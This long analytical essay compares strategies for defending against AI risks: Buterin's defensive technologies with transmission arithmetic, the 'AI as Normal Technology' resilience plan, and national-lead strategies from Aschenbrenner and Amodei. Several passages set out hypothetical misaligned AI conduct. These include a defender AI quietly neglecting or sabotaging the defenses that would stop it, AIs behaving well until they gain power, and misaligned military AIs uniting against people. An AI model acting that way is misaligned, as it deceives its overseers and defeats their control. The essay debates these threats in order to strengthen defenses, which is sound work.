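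Suppose that a share *a* of all transmission happens in places and among people that the defenses cover, and that the defenses cut this transmission by a factor *k*. Then:

R = R0 × [1 − a(1 − 1/k)]

The outbreak shrinks only if *a* is greater than (1 − 1/R0) / (1 − 1/k). The table gives the coverage needed for an R0 of 3, roughly that of the first strain of Covid, and for an R0 of 15, roughly that of measles.

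| Reduction where defenses work | Coverage needed, R0 = 3 | Coverage needed, R0 = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 80% | Impossible (R = 2.5 at full coverage) |
| 10 times | 74% | Impossible (R = 1.5 at full coverage) |
| 18 times | 71% | 99% |
| 20 times | 70% | 98% |

The claim about measles is true only near the top of Buterin's range, and only if the defenses cover nearly all transmission. Covering 99 percent means covering bedrooms, buses and crowded prisons, in poor countries as well as rich ones. A disease like the first strain of Covid would be much easier to stop, because the defenses could miss more than a quarter of transmission and still work.

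The row for a factor of 6 shows what remains without the rapid tests. The tests might at first miss a weapon designed to spread quietly, and some people who are warned will go to work anyway. The defense therefore depends heavily on early detection.

The reduction in R also depends on where the gaps are. If all three defenses miss the same 20 percent of transmission, together they cut R by a factor of about 4. If each misses its own random 20 percent, so that most places have at least two defenses, they cut R by a factor of about 7. Real gaps would probably be closer to the first case, because a town that can't afford filters usually can't afford tests either. The formula also assumes that people mix evenly. If they don't, a large region without defenses could sustain an outbreak by itself, even when the world average of R is below 1.

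Even defenses that fail to bring R below 1 can give people more time to respond. With an R0 of 15 and no defenses, an outbreak grows from a hundred new cases per round of infection to a million in about three and a half rounds. If R is 1.5, this takes about 23 rounds. At ten days per round, the time increases from five weeks to seven and a half months, which might be long enough to make a vaccine. Clean air also makes sequencing more useful. If better sensors could detect a new virus at a tenth of the number of cases that older ones needed, people would get about two more rounds of warning when R is 3, but almost 13 more when R is 1.2.

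The same arithmetic applies to Buterin's story of a pandemic in 2042. In the story, the disease disappears because air is heavily filtered and 60 percent of people wear masks and stay home when their devices tell them to. If those 60 percent neither caught nor spread the virus at all, R would fall by a factor of 2.5. Multiplying that by Buterin's factor of 4 for clean air gives a factor of 10, enough to stop any disease with an R0 below 10. The measures would therefore stop most respiratory diseases, but not measles, if those people were perfectly careful.

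All of this depends on the factors of 4, 3 and 1.5, which are Buterin's rough guesses, not trial results. The factor for air is easy to overestimate from laboratory tests. A lamp might kill 95 percent of the virus in an office but have a much smaller effect on infections, because the people who work there catch the disease from their children at home. To support a factor of 4, a trial would have to compare infections over a whole season between people who have cleaner air in most of the places where they spend time and similar people who don't. A trial of sequencing would need to measure how many people a new virus had infected by the time the alarm went off, and how often there were false alarms.

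### Is there a second AI to do the defending?

Kokotajlo's most important objection is that the second-strongest AI might not be loyal to anyone. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, nobody works out how to make an AI loyal until it is too late. The company that runs the leading AI wrongly thinks it has solved the problem, and its rivals have been racing too hard to do any better. People who wanted a trustworthy analyzer to protect them from a superintelligent persuader would not be able to get one.

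Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, adds in the comments on Kokotajlo's post that AI would develop the defensive technology in this scenario, and all the best AIs belong to one coalition. Those AIs could fail to invent a defense that would block a takeover, or could supply a version that doesn't work.

Tom Davidson, another researcher, replies that people might notice. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts listed a great idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train against it. Kokotajlo doubts that this would work. The AI could spend heavily on impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it, and people would never agree that the omission proved anything.

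Davidson's check is probably strongest for simple defenses. Everyone knows about air filters, so an AI that kept finding reasons to avoid them would look odd, and an engineer can measure how many particles a filter removes without trusting the AI that designed it. The check is much weaker for a new vaccine or a million lines of security software. This supports Buterin's emphasis on ordinary physical devices, but it doesn't help much with his second and third preconditions, which are about software and information.

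Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how far behind the frontier a defender can be. Kokotajlo fears that during an intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly improving AI, a defender six months behind would lose. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects the extra work of making an AI safe to delay a company by more than that. Davidson answers that filling the world with new infrastructure takes years, and so does an AI takeover, so a six-month lag seems fine.

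Davidson's point has some merit, because an AI that wants to survive without people first needs robots and factories to replace them. But slow construction would also delay the lamps and filters. Raschka calculates that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the public closed models by 93 days in general ability, which is about Kokotajlo's limit. That doesn't settle the matter either, because if AI progress became ten times faster, a three-month gap would represent as much progress as two and a half years do now.

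Some also doubt that people would bother with defenses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, asks where he can find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody built it beforehand. He adds that even after Covid, governments didn't shut down the research that makes pathogens more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defenses. A commenter called Viliam guesses that less than 1 percent of people would prepare, far below the 71 percent coverage that Buterin's plan needs for a disease like Covid.

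Buterin can reply that filters in a building protect everyone inside, including people who have never thought about pandemics. He also grants that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world. His claim is about a world in which AI has already made building things vastly faster. But a model that can design a pathogen might come years before robots that can fit every school with lamps, and in those years the defenses would depend on ordinary contractors and budgets.

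Hardening might also be insufficient if the attacker has an army. Kokotajlo accepts that Buterin's three preconditions might prevent a sudden, total victory for Consensus-1, but he doesn't think they would stop it from winning a war. If it commanded the robot forces of both the United States and China, France would need to defeat those forces as well as have an unhackable power grid. Lukas Finnveden, who also took part in the discussion, suggests that a government could give its military units AI systems from different companies. But if all the systems were misaligned, he thinks they might unite against people and divide the spoils. Davidson thinks one of them might instead inform on the others for a reward.

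Kokotajlo expects real events to be messier than his scenario, perhaps more like a war than a clean strike, and he agrees that longer timelines leave more room for defensive technology. He also agrees with Buterin that building one dominant AI isn't the only path forward and that treating all open-source AI as bad has become riskier. They mainly disagree about whether a trustworthy AI would exist close to the frontier at the critical moment.

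### The pause as a fallback

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety. They told him his plan would be fine if there were half a century to carry it out, but human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three after that. On that timeline, they said, speeding up the good technologies isn't enough, and somebody also has to slow down the dangerous ones.

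In his January 2025 essay, Buterin favored liability first. If he became convinced that stronger measures were needed, he would want the ability to cut computing power temporarily by 90 to 99 percent in an emergency. In the more advanced version of this proposal, every industrial-scale AI chip, but not consumer hardware, would contain a trusted component that lets it keep running only if it receives signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for all such chips or for none, so nobody could shut down a rival's chips while keeping their own running.

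Since the chips need all three signatures, any one of the bodies could stop them. A rogue AI that wanted to prevent a pause would have to win over all three, which makes the design sensible against a persuasive attacker. But any one body could also stop most of the world's AI by mistake, or threaten to do so for its own purposes. Treating everyone equally makes this power harder to abuse, but the plan still centralizes a great deal of power, even though defensive accelerationism began as an alternative to centralized power.

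A pause would also switch off most of the defender AI. The large models that search for software flaws and design vaccines run on industrial chips, so defenders would have only the remaining computing power and local models like the one on Buterin's laptop. Filters and software fixes would keep working. The benefit of the pause would therefore depend on how much hardening people had finished beforehand and how much they could do without the best models. If operators still fixed half of their remaining vulnerable systems every two months, 1.6 percent of the systems vulnerable at the start of a one-year pause would still be exposed at the end. If the loss of AI help slowed them to half every six months, a quarter would still be exposed.

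Buterin calls liability and a pause stopgaps because, like Toner, he expects dangerous capabilities to reach ordinary laptops, within about five years by his estimate. He wants to use the extra time to finish the defenses. In *My response to AI 2027* he still thought it safer for superintelligence to arrive in ten years than in three, and safer again in thirty. That view and his desire for a way to switch off nearly all of the world's industrial AI suggest he accepts that defense alone may not be enough on a short timeline.

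## What does the "AI as Normal Technology" plan ask of defenders?

Narayanan and Kapoor want many of the same defenses as Buterin, but their plan has no emergency switch. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they mostly ask defenders to strengthen their existing defenses. Companies should keep filtering email and fixing software, and use AI to do both better.

### Guarding the inbox

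"AI as Normal Technology" puts the main defenses downstream of the model, at the points where an attack reaches its target. In its phishing example, the model receives only innocent-looking requests, and the plan that connects them stays in the attacker's program.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject giving the model access to the user's files and search history, even though these might reveal that the user doesn't really work in marketing. Such access would break the security rule of least privilege, under which a program gets access only to what its task requires. It would also create a new target for data thieves.

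"AI as Normal Technology" would have defenders stop a phishing attack after the AI has written the email. A filter can catch the message, a browser can block the fake website, and the operating system can keep an intruder from getting any further. Training makes employees less likely to click. None of these defenses changes the AI that wrote the email, and all of them also work against emails written by people.

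Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 tailored emails. An email filter stops 90 percent, one in ten recipients of the rest types a password into a fake site, and a second login check stops 80 percent of the break-ins. The attacker gets into two accounts. If AI lets the attacker send ten times as many emails and makes each one three times as likely to fool a recipient, the same defenses let the attacker into 60 accounts. A filter that stops 99 percent and a login check that stops 93 percent would bring the number back to about two. Cutting the filter's miss rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would be a large improvement, but nobody would have to do anything about the attacker's model. The result is less reassuring if two accounts are enough for the attacker to shut down a hospital.

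Narayanan and Kapoor think training models to refuse harmful requests deters casual attackers and has made chatbots less likely to produce harmful or biased answers.

The internet security expert Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, agrees that defenses have to be downstream, since sophisticated users can always turn to open models. But Rescorla warns that an AI system's behavior becomes untrustworthy whenever it reads input from strangers. An AI email filter reads such input constantly, so it has the same weakness as Buterin's personal assistant. The current best practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do, so a sensible company would let its filter quarantine messages but not send them.

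### Every institution guards its own systems

In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, defensive AI finds software vulnerabilities, analyzes threats, and monitors the parts of a network that attackers can reach. It also screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences and helps moderators spot influence operations, in which many accounts secretly work together to push a message.

Each organization runs its own defenses, with no central agency in charge. A software company tests its code, a DNA company checks its orders, and a social media platform polices its accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hierarchy of control that runs from governments at the top down through model developers, application developers, organizations that deploy AI, and users. Nonproliferation places control as high in this hierarchy as possible, while resilience usually places it as low as possible.

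"AI as Normal Technology" prefers the lower rungs partly because central control would leave everyone relying on the same few models. In the 2000s, a similar reliance on Microsoft Windows let worms spread easily among computers.

"AI as Normal Technology" also argues against making models worse at dangerous tasks. A model that can't find bugs is no use to the people who fix them, and a determined attacker can train another model that finds them. On this view, Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro also hurts defenders, such as hospital security staff who might have wanted to use the model.

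The weakness of local control is that local institutions can be slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They find this reassuring about jobs, but it is bad news for defense, because a school district that takes ten years to reorganize its office work around AI may take as long to reorganize its security. In their 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that attackers don't face this delay, and instead base their argument about misuse on the offense–defense balance and on building resilience.

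### Four groups of measures

Narayanan and Kapoor sort their resilience measures into four groups:

1. Strengthening society in general, for example by protecting the free press and fair labor markets.
2. Building the capacity for good defenses and good policy, through research funding, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes AI, technical experts in government and better public understanding of AI.
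3. Practical steps that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, reporting of accidents, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
4. Steps that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. These include open model releases, wide availability of AI for defense, and having several regulators instead of one.

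Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies and hope that people who disagree about superintelligence can agree on them. They want governments to pursue the fourth group cautiously.

Defender AI depends most on a measure in the fourth group, which is making sure that every hospital, for example, can get a capable model. Paying a hospital to use AI for security belongs to the third group. If governments later had to change course, they could stop new open releases but not recall the old ones.

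### The same locks for a rogue AI

Narayanan and Kapoor say the defenses against misuse will also protect against misaligned AI, because a well-patched waterworks is harder for anyone to break into. They also propose controls on the AI itself, most of which don't require it to have good intentions. An organization can limit what the AI can access, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety limit. Stock exchanges installed circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

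The plan assumes that organizations hand over power slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let such a system run something important. However, an AI that behaved well until it had enough power would pass these early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem. They think being able to examine the inside of a suspect system gives defenders an advantage.

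The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, disputes the slow pace. The group thinks the boldest adopters matter more than the cautious ones. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says they mostly did so without going through their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in AI as Normal Technology that figures like this mix serious uses with mundane ones. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12 percent of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before.

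We can't infer much about rogue AI from either figure, because a doctor who asks ChatGPT a question hasn't given it control of anything. AI companies are probably the adopters to worry about. As the AI Futures Project points out, they face little regulation and already use their latest models in their own work. An AI inside one of these companies could gain a lot of access without passing through the slow institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

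The group also thinks the comparison with phishing stops holding once AI is far more capable than people. It cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will probably protect you from ordinary criminals, but nothing will protect you from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. The CIA has opponents of this kind, so it worries about whether its employees are Russian spies as well as about network security. The AI Futures Project accepts controls as a way to gain time while AI is close to human level. After that, it wants AI whose goals give it no reason to attack.

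A defender AI is in the same position as the CIA employee. The group objects, as Kokotajlo did to Buterin, that the defender's AI might be misaligned too, though it grants that defense might be possible if some AIs are aligned.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the limits on an AI's power are mostly outside the AI. An AI can improve its own design, but that doesn't give it the password to a bank or a license to practice medicine. This is a good reply as long as people keep granting access carefully and the AI can't steal the password. They acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology that their thesis might be wrong, that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about all of it.

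In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo and others from the opposing side. Both sides agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should never make alignment the last line of defense. They also agreed that wider use of AI may help defenders learn to respond to cyberattacks.

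They still disagreed about how long other controls would work. The *AI 2027* side expected them to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well and more cheaply, came into use within a decade. The three *AI 2027* authors' median forecasts for when such AI would be developed were 2030, 2033 and 2035. If these co-authors of theirs are right, Narayanan and Kapoor's plan will remain useful for roughly five to ten years.

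The statement also says that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, which limits its use for interception. A defender AI at a power station could report an intruder, but a person would have to decide whether to disconnect the turbines, and an automated attack might be over by then. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay suggests getting around this by building narrow automatic tools for the parts that need great speed and leaving people in charge of the whole. This approach works best when engineers know in advance what the tool should do, as they do with a circuit breaker.

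### The argument with Derek Thompson

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, calls the 2025 essay one of the best and wisest things anyone has written about AI, but asks what happens if it's wrong. He notes that new technologies normally set off a race between offense and defense that ends in a new equilibrium, as with locks and lockpicks. He thinks an AI that builds better AI might not follow this pattern, since earlier technologies such as cars never "transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who puts the chance of self-improving AI by 2028 at 60 percent.

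According to Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute reply, Thompson worries that dangerous abilities will emerge in one field after another, surprising even the developers. He concludes that governments may need to take extraordinary steps, including keeping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that he leaves these steps vague, and they offer their own account of what makes an intervention extraordinary.

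One mark is that the intervention is precautionary, so it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated the harm. Another is that it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal misuses. The last is that it bypasses normal government process, for example through an emergency declaration. An intervention with more of these marks needs a stronger justification. Narayanan and Kapoor consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild and chip export controls modest. Licenses for AI models and restrictions on open weights are much more severe. Buterin's emergency cut in computing power would have at least the first two marks, however carefully he designed the signatures.

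Their evidence that a country can do without such measures is the history of automated bug-finding. Fuzzers and symbolic execution engines, which work out what inputs would send a program down each of its possible paths, have been better than humans at finding vulnerabilities for years. Anyone could download these tools, and both attackers and defenders got them. Defenders also had better access to the systems they were testing, and the tools became a standard part of defense. Narayanan and Kapoor say that language models improve on these tools, but that society has already adapted to the larger jump from unaided people to machines.

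This is evidence that free access to a powerful hacking tool needn't end in disaster, but it is weaker evidence about language models, because they can do more of the attacker's work. Turning a crash that a fuzzer finds into a break-in has usually taken a skilled person days or weeks, whereas the model that Ament and colleagues tested wrote working attacks itself. The evidence also comes from software that somebody was maintaining, and a free fuzzer did very little for a school whose server nobody updated.

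Narayanan and Kapoor say that attackers completely had the upper hand for a while during the earlier transition, when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect the AI transition to be rough too. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended and "will be at real risk". They consider projects that give defenders early access to strong models, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, important but insufficient. They also want AI-assisted red-teaming (friendly attacks that look for weaknesses) for under-defended institutions as well as technology companies, and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) that cover more than technology companies' products.

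Rescorla is more pessimistic about the near future and thinks attackers have the advantage now and may keep it for some time, because they have similar tools and will often find the same flaws before defenders can deploy patches. Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model to find and fix many flaws in Firefox, but Mozilla had early access to the model. Rescorla adds that many critical systems are short of money and staff, and that the volunteers and small teams behind important open-source software often lack the resources to put security first.

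Narayanan and Kapoor write that for resilience to work, the US government has to pass laws, fund defenses, coordinate its agencies and get warnings quickly to the people who need them. They call its record "underwhelming". They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency and auditing. They suspect that extraordinary measures are tempting largely because a president can order them unilaterally, whereas resilience needs many people to do their jobs well.

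### Biology and the DNA orders

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than it is an internet risk, because information about bioweapons is already online and existing defenses will work against terrorists who use AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post from May 2026, calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk, since AI has only to lower the skill needed to make a pathogen and doesn't have to go rogue. It says the 2025 essay has no answer to this. That is a little unfair, because the essay does propose stopping terrorists when they try to obtain materials, but it spends only a few sentences on the problem, which is too little for what may be the worst case.

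Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 reply to Thompson gives more detail on biological weapons. Making one takes materials, equipment and practical know-how, and they would intervene at those steps. They want better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and AI that evaluates how risky a new compound is. They would also have trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the other defenses.

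How well downstream defense works depends on what is holding terrorists back. Rescorla recalls an experiment in which two physicists with doctorates designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published literature. Secrecy about designs was evidently not the main obstacle, and a chatbot wouldn't have made it much easier for them to get uranium. With chemical and biological weapons, many of the starting materials are readily available and the lab work is the hard part. AI could help with that work, and there is already some evidence that models outperform experts on questions about biological lab technique. So downstream defense is weaker here than the comparison with the internet suggests, because AI could look at a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, which a web page can't do.

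This makes the plan depend heavily on DNA screening, which still needed work in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor were asking governments to implement better screening, and Rescorla warned that AI might help people design variants that get past the controls at commercial labs. Neither source gives figures for how many companies screen their orders or how many disguised orders those companies miss, and without them nobody can say whether screening is enough.

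DNA screening also fits badly with the idea that each institution protects its own systems. A hospital that improves its security protects itself, but a DNA company that screens its orders mostly protects strangers, and it pays for the screening and loses the sale. The companies also need to talk to each other. Suppose every company catches 95 percent of disguised orders and a terrorist tries five companies in turn. If the companies refuse orders without telling anyone, the terrorist has about a 23 percent chance of getting the DNA from at least one of them. If the first refusal leads to an arrest, the chance is 5 percent. The software is the same in both cases, and the chance falls only because someone is responsible for receiving reports and acting on them.

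### Better than nonproliferation, but is it enough?

The case for resilience over nonproliferation is fairly strong. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Toner, think limits on access only delay the threat. If a country has relied on such limits and someone steals the weights of a dangerous model, it has few other defenses. Better hospital security still works after the theft, and it also works against criminals who don't use AI.

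The AI Futures Project doubts even this much. It suggests that a government would find it easier to cut off money to terrorists in a world with a few large banks than in one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Similarly, officials could ask three AI companies to block a new kind of attack the same day, but they couldn't ask everyone who has downloaded a model. Central control is probably better for reacting quickly, but dispersed defenses are better for surviving a failure at the center, so a country might reasonably want some of each. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this when they say that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run.

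Even if "AI as Normal Technology" is right that resilience is better than nonproliferation, resilience may not be enough. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10 percent with no policy, 9 percent with nonproliferation and 5 percent with resilience, resilience would be the right policy, but the country would still face a one in twenty chance of catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to these numbers, because they think probability estimates of AI catastrophe have no proper foundation. They may be right, but that also makes the sufficiency claim harder to support, since they can't say that resilience brings the risk down to an acceptable level if nobody can estimate the risk. They could use more ordinary measurements instead. Inspectors could check how many hospitals can keep treating patients for a week without computers, or send DNA companies disguised test orders and count how many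 get through. Narayanan and Kapoor are already turning one of their projects into an early warning system for when AI agents become capable of transforming particular fields. Similar measurements of defenses would show whether the schools and power grids were keeping up.

"AI as Normal Technology" plans for the median outcome. This is sensible for the job market but risky for disasters, because a defense that is good enough in the median future can still fail in a quarter of the others.

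Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence does support the claim that ordinary institutions could probably keep most AI misuse within bounds if governments paid for and organized the work, and if AI stayed within the range that the 2025 essay describes. On the first condition, they warn in the 2026 essay that if policymakers don't invest heavily in resilience, events may force them into the extraordinary measures that the plan was meant to avoid.

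## What would a national lead in AI be used to defend?

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on thousands of separate institutions, many of them short of money. A national-lead strategy instead gives the most important defensive work to one government and its allies, assuming they will have better AI than any potential attacker. The lead has to protect people from rival states, terrorists with new weapons and the AI itself. It is much better suited to holding off rival states than to stopping terrorists.

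### What Aschenbrenner wants a lead for

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness is still the fullest statement of the strategy. He wants the United States and its allies to be about two years ahead of China when superintelligence arrives, and he proposes four uses for that lead.

The most obvious use is military superiority. In the Gulf War of 1991, a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. At ten years of progress per year, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of military technology. A three-month lead would equal only two and a half years, which is a small advantage. He adds, however,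 that if AI starts improving itself very quickly, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones, and that this might be enough to be decisive.

The country would also use its lead to build new defenses, especially against missiles. Stopping 99 percent of 300 Iranian missiles was a great success, but the same rate against 1,000 nuclear warheads would let ten through. The robot factories matter because they could build enough interceptors to send several at each warhead. If each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of hitting, ten per warhead would let through about one warhead in 1,000. This assumes that the interceptors fail independently, but a decoy that fools one will probably fool the others.

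Aschenbrenner would use part of the lead for safety. The leading country might delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or use much of its computing power to research how to control AI instead of making it more capable. A six-month delay would leave a country with a two-year lead still 18 months ahead, but it would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind, so he expects that no country with so short a lead would slow down.

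A country with a six-month lead in AI gives up some of its military advantage whenever it uses part of that lead to work on safety. If progress is very fast, the lead has the most military value at the same time that safety researchers need it.

Finally, he would use the lead to set rules for everyone else. His model is nuclear policy, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for nonproliferation, backed by American military power. Once it was clear that China couldn't win, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on dangerous AI.

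He thinks a treaty before that point is unrealistic because the gains from cheating would be too large. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons and would have gained little by secretly building a few more. With AI, a few months of secret work might bring total victory. Cheating would still be a risk after an American victory, since the rules would hold only while the United States stayed far enough ahead to enforce them and could find a hidden project in time.

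### What AI would do and what American power would do

Defender AI gets only part of this work.

| Danger | What AI would do | What American power would do |
|---|---|---|
| Missile attack | Improve sensors and targeting, and run the factories that make interceptors | Field the shield, and threaten or destroy the launchers |
| Engineered pathogen | Nothing specific | Keep other states and terrorists from getting the AI |
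| Rogue AI | Help with safety research | Keep rivals far enough behind that the country can slow down |
| A rival's superintelligence | Hack or disable the rival's forces | Offer a deal, with force behind it |

The row on pathogens is the surprising one, because Situational Awareness describes the danger vividly. Aschenbrenner imagines weapons that spread silently, kill on command and are cheap enough for terrorist groups. He also worries that North Korea, whose bioweapons program may be limited mainly by how few top scientists it has, could steal the right model and replace them with millions of superintelligent ones. Yet his chapter on national security relies on guarding the weights and enforcing nonproliferation, and doesn't mention vaccines, air filters or sensors as protection.

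A country leads in AI when it has the best models but, as Toner points out, a terrorist doesn't need the best model. The United States could be two years ahead of China and still face a group running a model as good as the best one from two years earlier. If that model can help make a pathogen, the lead is useful only if somebody spent those two years preparing for that threat.

### Which of his forecasts have held

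When Aschenbrenner published the essay in June 2024, he rated Chinese models as comparable at best to those of second-tier American labs. He correctly predicted that China would still be a serious competitor. In July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 rattled Silicon Valley by approaching the performance of the best American models. By Raschka's count, its successor was 93 days behind the best public closed models in December. That lead is much closer to the two months Aschenbrenner feared than to the two years he wanted. Labs in both countries may have better models that they haven't released.

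He was less accurate about how China would catch up. He expected it to steal algorithms or model weights from American labs and to outbuild the United States in datacenters and power. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says instead that Chinese models came within a few months of the frontier through industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Securing the weights doesn't prevent this, since the developer has to sell the outputs to make money. Amodei thought in January 2026 that China was still several years behind in making the best chips in quantity, so it hasn't outbuilt the United States yet.

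Aschenbrenner also expected both governments to start taking AI seriously, and to a large extent they have. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organization RAND, describes an American plan that treats AI as a race to win and a Chinese policy of using AI throughout the economy. Neither is quite the all-out government push for superintelligence that Aschenbrenner expected. He forecast some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and worried that superintelligence might arrive during a war over Taiwan. It is too early to say whether either will happen.

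His practical advice has had a mixed reception. He warned that American labs would leak key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months unless they tightened their security immediately. Twenty-four months later, Anthropic was still proposing a law requiring leading developers to protect their model weights from spies and disloyal employees. He also wanted the big computing clusters built in the United States rather than in dictatorships offering ready funding. But Amodei wrote in 2026 that some less democratic countries have large datacenters, often because companies from democracies built them there.

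Overall, he was right about the rivalry, but this weakens his plan, because China is catching up so fast that there is little lead to use for anything.

### Amodei's alliance of democracies

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its supply chains, building quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use AI for military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually find it better to stop competing and take the same bargain.

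Aschenbrenner would make his offer to adversaries when the race is effectively over, while Amodei would start recruiting other countries during it. Recruiting early gives third countries a reason to help the coalition and might make the arrangement look less like conquest, but it also requires the coalition to share valuable technology while its lead is still small.

Most of the defensive uses of AI in this essay involve information. Amodei saw no strong reason to think that AI naturally favors democracy, since it is likely to make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He hoped that democracies with superior AI could counter autocrats' influence campaigns and give people living under autocrats AI services that their governments can't block, though those governments would presumably call this an attack. His example is a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović, an organizer who helped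 bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, that everyone could carry in their pocket.

By January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei was much more worried. He asks the reader to picture powerful AI as a country of 50 million geniuses in a datacenter. If one state's military controlled such a country and nobody else had anything similar, he thinks the result would resemble a war between humans and mice. He argues that defenses, such as drones to counter drones and better network security to stop hackers, will work only with comparably powerful AI behind them, so whether countermeasures succeed depends on how much AI each side has.

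If Amodei is right, a country without frontier AI of its own can defend itself only by joining an alliance that has it. That is incompatible with Buterin's plan, which needs a city with ordinary air filters and a decent local model to be able to hold out against a smarter attacker. Amodei's claim seems plausible for drones and network security, where each side responds to the other's moves, but it is less plausible for air filters, which work the same way however clever the person who released the virus is.

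### Why he expects little from biological defense

Amodei fears biological attacks more than any other kind of misuse by individuals. He argues that someone able to make a plague today probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while the disturbed loner who might want to kill millions of strangers lacks the skill. An AI that guided the loner step by step through months of lab work would remove that protection. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in some relevant tasks.

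He gives three lines of defense. AI companies can train their models to refuse and add classifiers, separate systems that detect and block dangerous outputs. Governments can require such precautions. Society can defend itself against the pathogens directly, with early detection, air purification, protective equipment and quick vaccines.

Amodei thinks expectations for direct defense "should be limited", because a pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require organizing huge numbers of people very quickly. If each infected person infects three others and a round of infection takes ten days, a hundred cases become a million in about twelve weeks. A vaccine that arrived in 100 days would be extraordinarily fast, but it would still come too late for those million people. In his July 2026 statement, Amodei called defense against such agents a multi-year task even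 in the best case and gave Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine program, as his example.

So Amodei's main defense is prevention, and it has some large gaps. The classifiers account for close to 5 percent of Anthropic's cost of running some of its models, and no law stops a competitor from leaving them out to save money. Screening of DNA orders was also poor. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu. The previous section's example of a company that catches 95 percent of dangerous orders was therefore very optimistic.

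The January essay leaves a bigger gap on open-weight models. It hardly discusses them, although a classifier on Anthropic's servers has no effect on a model running on someone else's. In July, after Kimi K3, Amodei accepted that open models may be riskier than closed ones. He opposed banning American businesses from using these models, because a ban on legitimate businesses would be unlikely to stop terrorists. He proposed keeping chips from China, cracking down on distillation, and requiring safety testing of all sufficiently capable models before release.

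Amodei says this testing would have to be global to work, with even the Chinese Communist Party taking part. He thinks China may agree because it doesn't want a plague either. The plan for the danger that frightens him most therefore depends on cooperation with the country that the lead is meant to defeat.

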